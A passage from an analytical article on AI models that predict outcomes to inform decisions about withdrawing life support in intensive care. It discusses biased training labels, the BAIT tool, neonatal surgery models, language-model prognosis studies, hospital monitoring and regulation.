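| Aged 70, disability possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Aged 85, disability possibly acceptable | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 70, disability most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Age and the patient's or family's values were among the most important criteria. The expected length of stay hardly mattered, although doctors had suggested including it. Individual choices remained hard to predict. The model typically assigned a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor had picked, against 33% for guessing, even on the choices that the researchers used to fit it.

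For five of the 12 criteria, the doctor has to forecast impairment of the patient's heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut after intensive care. If the doctor wrongly expects severe brain damage, the system reports what colleagues would do for a patient who will have it. So although BAIT keeps contaminated labels out of its training data, a mistaken prognosis can still enter with each new patient.

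The invented patients also had no diagnosis, and doctors saw each one at a single moment, whereas real teams reassess a patient over days. Thoral and colleagues did not test the system on real patients. Four of the eleven authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

### Comparing the model with real decisions about newborns

An earlier version of BAIT concerns necrotising enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease that mainly affects very premature babies. When the bowel perforates or medical treatment fails, doctors and parents have to choose between surgery and comfort care. Up to half of the babies die around the time of the operation, and many survivors have lasting disabilities. In *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023) asked Dutch specialists to judge 35 hypothetical cases.

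*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting models with decisions about 40 infants at the university hospital in Groningen, half of whom had received surgery and half comfort care. One model used the choices of 17 Groningen experts, and the other used those of all 62 experts nationwide.

| | Groningen experts | All Dutch experts |
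|---|---|---|
| Median share advising surgery, infants who had surgery | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Median share advising surgery, infants who had comfort care | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| Share needed to count as advice for surgery | 76% | 89% |
| Agreement with the actual decision | 85% | 80% |

The agreement figures are inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds in the third row using the same 40 infants. The thresholds are also far above a simple majority. For about three-quarters of the infants who received comfort care, the nationwide model estimated that more than 56% of experts would have advised surgery. Groningen's doctors may have been more reluctant to operate than their colleagues elsewhere. Its experts chose surgery in 53% of their answers to the hypothetical cases, compared with 62% for the others. Experts may also be more willing to choose surgery for a hypothetical baby than for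 a real one.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the decisions were right. Three infants had surgery although both models classed them as candidates for comfort care. Two died, and the third had normal cognitive development at age two. Five other infants received comfort care although at least one model favoured surgery. In three of these cases, the parents had preferred comfort care. All five infants died, so nobody knows whether an operation would have saved them.

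### Candour, and the risk of preserving habits

BAIT has an advantage over a mortality model trained on contaminated labels, because families can tell what its number describes. A family that hears "9% of doctors would continue treatment" knows that the number describes doctors, whereas a family that hears "a 9% chance of recovery" will take it as a fact about the illness, even if it mostly reflects past withdrawals. BAIT also uses colours to show how strongly each criterion pushes towards continuing or withdrawing treatment, so a team can see when age outweighs everything else and question whether it should.

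But a percentage can also put pressure on a doctor. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their system may reinforce majority opinion. They think that showing shares instead of a recommendation partly prevents this, but they have not tested it. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest updating their model continuously with real decisions. If doctors had consulted the model first, the update would include decisions the model had influenced as if they were new expert opinion, much as retraining a mortality model can reinforce its earlier predictions.

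The percentage also depends on whom the developers ask. *Navigating end-of-life decision-making on ECLS discontinuation in children* reports a survey about children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, when the machine is not achieving its purpose. In Northern Europe, 68% of respondents chose to stop all life support and give comfort care, as did 62% in Western Europe. Respondents in Southern and Eastern Europe tended to prefer leaving the machine on without adding treatment. A system built in Stockholm could therefore give different advice about the same child than one built in Rome.

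Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal, so asking the public would not necessarily lead to longer treatment. BAIT has no information about which patients recover, which makes it a poor second opinion on prognosis. It is most useful for examining values and local habits.

### When the doctor and the model agree

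Hospitals commonly rely on a doctor to catch a model's mistakes. This works less well if the doctor and the model learned from the same distorted record, which does not show when a poor prognosis was wrong.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover if treatment continued. A doctor gives a poor prognosis to 20 of these 200 and to 720 of the other 800. A model has the same error rates. Its value as a second opinion depends on whether it makes mistakes about the same patients as the doctor.

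| Mistakes of doctor and model | Both give a poor prognosis | Of these, would recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 650 patients | 2 (0.3%) |
| Identical | 740 patients | 20 (2.7%) |

If the doctor's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, agreement between them lowers the chance of a wrongly hopeless prognosis from 2.7% to 0.3%, but if their mistakes are identical, consulting the model adds nothing. Doctors cannot use outcomes to distinguish these cases if they withdraw treatment from everyone with two poor prognoses, because all those patients die. The agreement rate is more informative because it is about 82% across all patients if the mistakes are unrelated and about 100% if they are identical. Near-perfect agreement is therefore a reason to doubt that the model provides an independent opinion.

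Researchers still often treat an AI advisor's agreement with doctors as a sign of quality. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with doctors' decisions about who could leave intensive care. This is a reasonable start for discharge, because a hospital can later check whether the patients got worse. After life support is withdrawn, the hospital cannot check whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

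Disagreement can be more useful. If the model predicts a better outcome than the doctor does, the team has a reason to wait and repeat the tests. A hospital could even decide that a forecast may delay withdrawing treatment but never justify it. Some patients who cannot recover would then be treated for longer.

### How forecasts change doctors' judgment

A reviewing doctor who has already seen the model's prediction may no longer have an independent opinion. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 51 American oncologists in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. The oncologists estimated the life expectancy of three hypothetical patients with lung cancer, then saw a forecast from a fictional algorithm and estimated again. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark. The researchers took this benchmark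 from a published prognostic index and adjusted it with specialists' advice.

The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% before the forecast to about 76% afterwards. A forecast in months raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, but one that only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients raised it by 2 points, which could easily be chance.

However, the researchers had centred the forecasts given in months on the benchmark. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the algorithm predicted 18 to 24 months. Doctors who adopted the forecast were therefore accurate by definition. The experiment is good evidence that doctors move towards a number they see, but it does not show that they would notice a wrong one. If treatment limits had distorted the benchmark, the doctors would have moved towards the distorted figure, and the study would still have recorded an improvement.

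The forecasts hardly changed what the oncologists recommended. Referrals to palliative care rose by 0.7 percentage points and recommendations to discuss future care by 1.3 points. The oncologists were not asked about stopping treatment, and they knew that no real patient was involved. In the Pennsylvania trial, where prompts accompanied the predictions, doctors did talk with patients about their wishes more often.

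Researchers have to show doctors a bad forecast to learn whether they resist it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a suitable design, in which doctors in a simulated intensive care room treated patients with sepsis after receiving safe or unsafe advice from an AI system. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the researchers 93% of the time about whether the advice was safe. To study withdrawal of life support, researchers could attach a falsely hopeless forecast to the records of patients who eventually recovered, so they would know that a decision to withdraw was wrong.

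Doctors may also have legal reasons to follow the model. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked participants, including German doctors and laypeople, to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. As its title states, following the advice can reduce liability. If courts reason similarly, a doctor who withdraws treatment after a forecast of no recovery gains some legal protection, even though nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

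### Language models as prognostic advisors

A doctor can also ask a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT for a prognosis. These models are trained on vast amounts of text, which presumably includes published survival figures for conditions such as brain haemorrhage. Their predictions could therefore reflect past withdrawals of treatment even if the models were never trained on hospital records, and a supervisor has no practical way to trace a prediction to the patients whose outcomes influenced it.

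In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant data on 435 Taiwanese intensive care patients with brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom died in hospital. They compared its predictions with those of a model trained on other patients from the same hospitals. The table shows how many patients each method estimated to have at least a 50% risk of death.

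| Method | AUC | Patients who died, rated at 50% or more | Survivors rated at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain request | 0.874 | 96.5% | 44% |
| With examples of past patients | 0.861 | 98.8% | 62% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 89.5% | 35% |
| With examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 89.5% | 33% |
| Trained model | 0.913 | 58.1% | 5% |

The language model ranked patients well, but its predicted risks were much too high. With the plain request, it gave about 237 patients a risk of at least 50%, which implies at least 118 deaths even if everyone else had no risk. The wording of the request also changed the results considerably. Including example patients in the prompt made the model predict higher risks for survivors, possibly because all the example patients had died.

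The outcome was death from any cause, so it included deaths after doctors limited treatment. The trained model could have learned when doctors at those hospitals limit treatment, because it was trained on their data. The language model could not have learned this. The trained model's higher AUC therefore doesn't prove that it predicted the course of the illness itself any better.

*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, with predicted risks that were too low. GPT-5 predicted death or disability at discharge for 175 patients at a Japanese hospital, 79% of whom died or were disabled. Its AUC was 0.85, the same as a trained model's. Its average squared error was 17% larger than if it had given every patient a 79% risk, though that difference could be due to chance. When the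 researchers added the trained model's prediction to the prompt, GPT-5's predicted risks improved, probably because they moved towards that prediction. A language model that has seen another model's forecast is therefore not an independent check on it.

Some of the errors came from reading the brain scans. In one patient, GPT-5 apparently mistook a harmless calcification for blood and predicted a poor outcome, but the patient left hospital with almost no disability. A doctor can catch such an error by looking at the scan, but can't tell from it when a predicted percentage is too pessimistic because earlier patients had their treatment withdrawn.

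Other studies find that language models rank patients about as well as existing methods. In a Swiss study described in *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.85 for patients after cardiac arrest, against 0.83 for clinical scores. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to predict a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain in the days after a burst aneurysm. Its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.75, against 0.71 to 0.76 for two intensive care specialists. Predicting this complication is a fairer test than predicting death, because a panel that did not know the predictions decided who had it, and doctors do not cause it by withdrawing treatment.

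AI advice about limiting treatment can also be inconsistent and biased. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered a question about a patient with a poor prognosis and no advance directive. In one session it recommended counselling the family against aggressive care, and in another it called that answer wrong. The researchers needed seven attempts to get a majority answer. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* found that the same model's answers about palliative care were often biased by ethnicity, age and diagnosis.

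Adding similar past patients to a language model's prompt could reintroduce contaminated labels. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* reduced differences between demographic groups and improved accuracy with this method. But if some of the past patients died after doctors withdrew treatment, the prompt presents their deaths as evidence about the next patient. A developer could label such cases or leave them out if the records identify them.

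*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* proposes that language models be used for prognosis in intensive care only in supervised research and pilot projects. This limit seems justified for decisions about life support. A pilot should at least keep the model version and the wording of the request constant. Kuo and colleagues could not identify exactly which model version the ChatGPT website was using, so nobody can repeat their test precisely.

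### Checks before a hospital adopts a model

The easiest safeguard is for developers to state which treatment a prediction assumes, as van Geloven and colleagues recommend. A supervisor can ask a language model for the risk of death if full treatment continues for at least a week, and for the risk under usual care. If the two figures are always the same, the model is not distinguishing between the two treatment assumptions. Different figures would not show that either is correct, and stating the assumed treatment does not correct a prediction already distorted by treatment decisions in the data.

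Developers should also report how many deaths followed a treatment limitation, and when. Suppose a model gives 100 test patients almost no chance of recovery. Three recover, 37 die despite full treatment and 60 die after treatment is withdrawn. If the developer reports only the total of 97 deaths, the model looks almost perfect. If the 60 are listed separately, readers can see that anywhere from 3% to 63% might have recovered with continued treatment. Listing them separately doesn't narrow that range, but it keeps hospitals from mistaking 3% for an established figure.

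Test data from places with little withdrawal can narrow it, as the Korean and Italian data did for cardiac arrest. Researchers are collecting more such data. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) is a multicentre study of patients whose life support continued. As with the Korean and Italian comparisons, differences in patients or intensive care could still make the results misleading.

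Supervisors can also ask doctors to write down their forecast before seeing the model's, as the oncologists did. Supervisors can then compare forecasts to see how often the model's merely matches the doctor's, and how far doctors change theirs after seeing the model's.

### Monitoring and trials

Once doctors use a model, a hospital should track treatment and survival as well as accuracy, since the AUC can rise while more patients die. Survival is the more important measure, but changes in it take too long to detect to give early warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in good outcomes from 26% to 23%, a hospital would need about 3,200 patients before the model was introduced and 3,200 after. The Pittsburgh centre treated 2,391 comatose cardiac arrest patients in 13 years, so it would need about 17 years of data for each period.

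Changes in treatment show up much sooner. If the share of patients taken off life support within three days rose from 25% to 35%, about 330 patients before the change and 330 after would usually be enough to detect it. Pittsburgh would have that many in less than two years. This increase would be a reason to review individual cases and perhaps suspend the model while some similar patients are still being kept on treatment. It would not prove harm, because the patients might have been sicker or more of them might have refused treatment.

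Only a randomised trial can reliably separate the model's effect from other changes, and it would need many hospitals to detect a three-point drop in recoveries. It should also include patients for whom doctors ignored the forecast. Such studies are rare. *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* reviewed 57 studies, of which 12 developed or tested prediction models and only two applied them prospectively in clinical care.

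Even a large trial of this kind would not reveal mistakes that the model shares with current practice. A trial comparing current practice with a longer period of treatment would reveal more about mistaken withdrawals.

### Giving less weight to doubtful outcomes

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* acknowledges that its proposal, to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, leaves the model less data to learn from. The earlier example of 100 patients with identical findings shows a second drawback. Doctors continued treatment for 20, of whom 5 recovered, and withdrew it from 80, who all died. The last column gives the number of equally weighted patients that would provide about the same precision.

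| Weight given to the 80 deaths | Estimated chance of recovery | Equivalent number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full weight) | 5% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 90 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 64 |
| 0 (left out) | 25% | 20 |

The right weight depends on how many of the 80 would have recovered, which the data don't show. If one in ten would have, the true recovery rate is 13% and the right weight is about 0.23. If none would have, the right weight is 1. If more than a quarter would have, even a weight of 0, which leaves the deaths out, gives too low an estimate. Choosing a weight therefore means guessing how many patients would have recovered, so developers should report results for several weights, as with any labelling method.

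The article also suggests searching large datasets for decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or for patients whom they treated even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. Doctors deciding without AI would still have withdrawn treatment from some patients, and those who treated patients despite a poor prediction may have had reasons for hope that they didn't record.

The article also requires AI to be at least as accurate as the alternatives before hospitals use it in decisions about futile treatment. That is sensible where outcomes are known, but for patients taken off life support, nobody can measure the accuracy of either the doctor or the model.

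### Waiting before an irreversible decision

Of these safeguards, only a waiting period can save a patient whom both the doctor and the model have misjudged. It also leaves fewer unknown outcomes in the data. Thoral and colleagues found that doctors preferred the one-week trial when the prognosis was uncertain, so many might accept a delay in such cases.

Waiting burdens patients and families and keeps beds from other people who need them. Some patients will survive with disabilities they would not have wanted, and when a patient is known to have refused treatment, clinicians should not delay honoring that refusal to get a better forecast. No fixed delay suits every illness. Three days can be too short after cardiac arrest, while a baby with a perforated bowel may need surgery within hours, so waiting amounts to deciding against surgery.

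### What current rules require

The 2025 European resuscitation guidelines set a 72-hour wait and require two signs of a poor outcome. They are professional guidance, not law, and they don't cover head injury, cancer or preterm birth.

Two other documents set standards for research. TRIPOD+AI, from April 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Its items include a description, where relevant, of the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. PROBAST+AI, from March 2025, helps reviewers judge a model's quality, risk of bias and suitability for its intended use. Neither is a law, and a developer could satisfy the treatment item in TRIPOD+AI by stating that the analysis ignored withdrawal.

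In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in nonbinding guidance, issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. Independent review offers limited protection against contaminated labels, because a doctor may see that a prediction rests on age and depth of coma without learning how many of the deaths in the model's training data followed withdrawal of life support.

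The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. AI systems that are medical devices count as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Their developers must examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight, which includes making users aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

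The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement covers a model that learns from its own effects, but not withdrawals of treatment that doctors decided on before the model existed. The developer would have to find those when examining the training data for bias, and could miss them by only comparing error rates between men and women or between ethnic groups.
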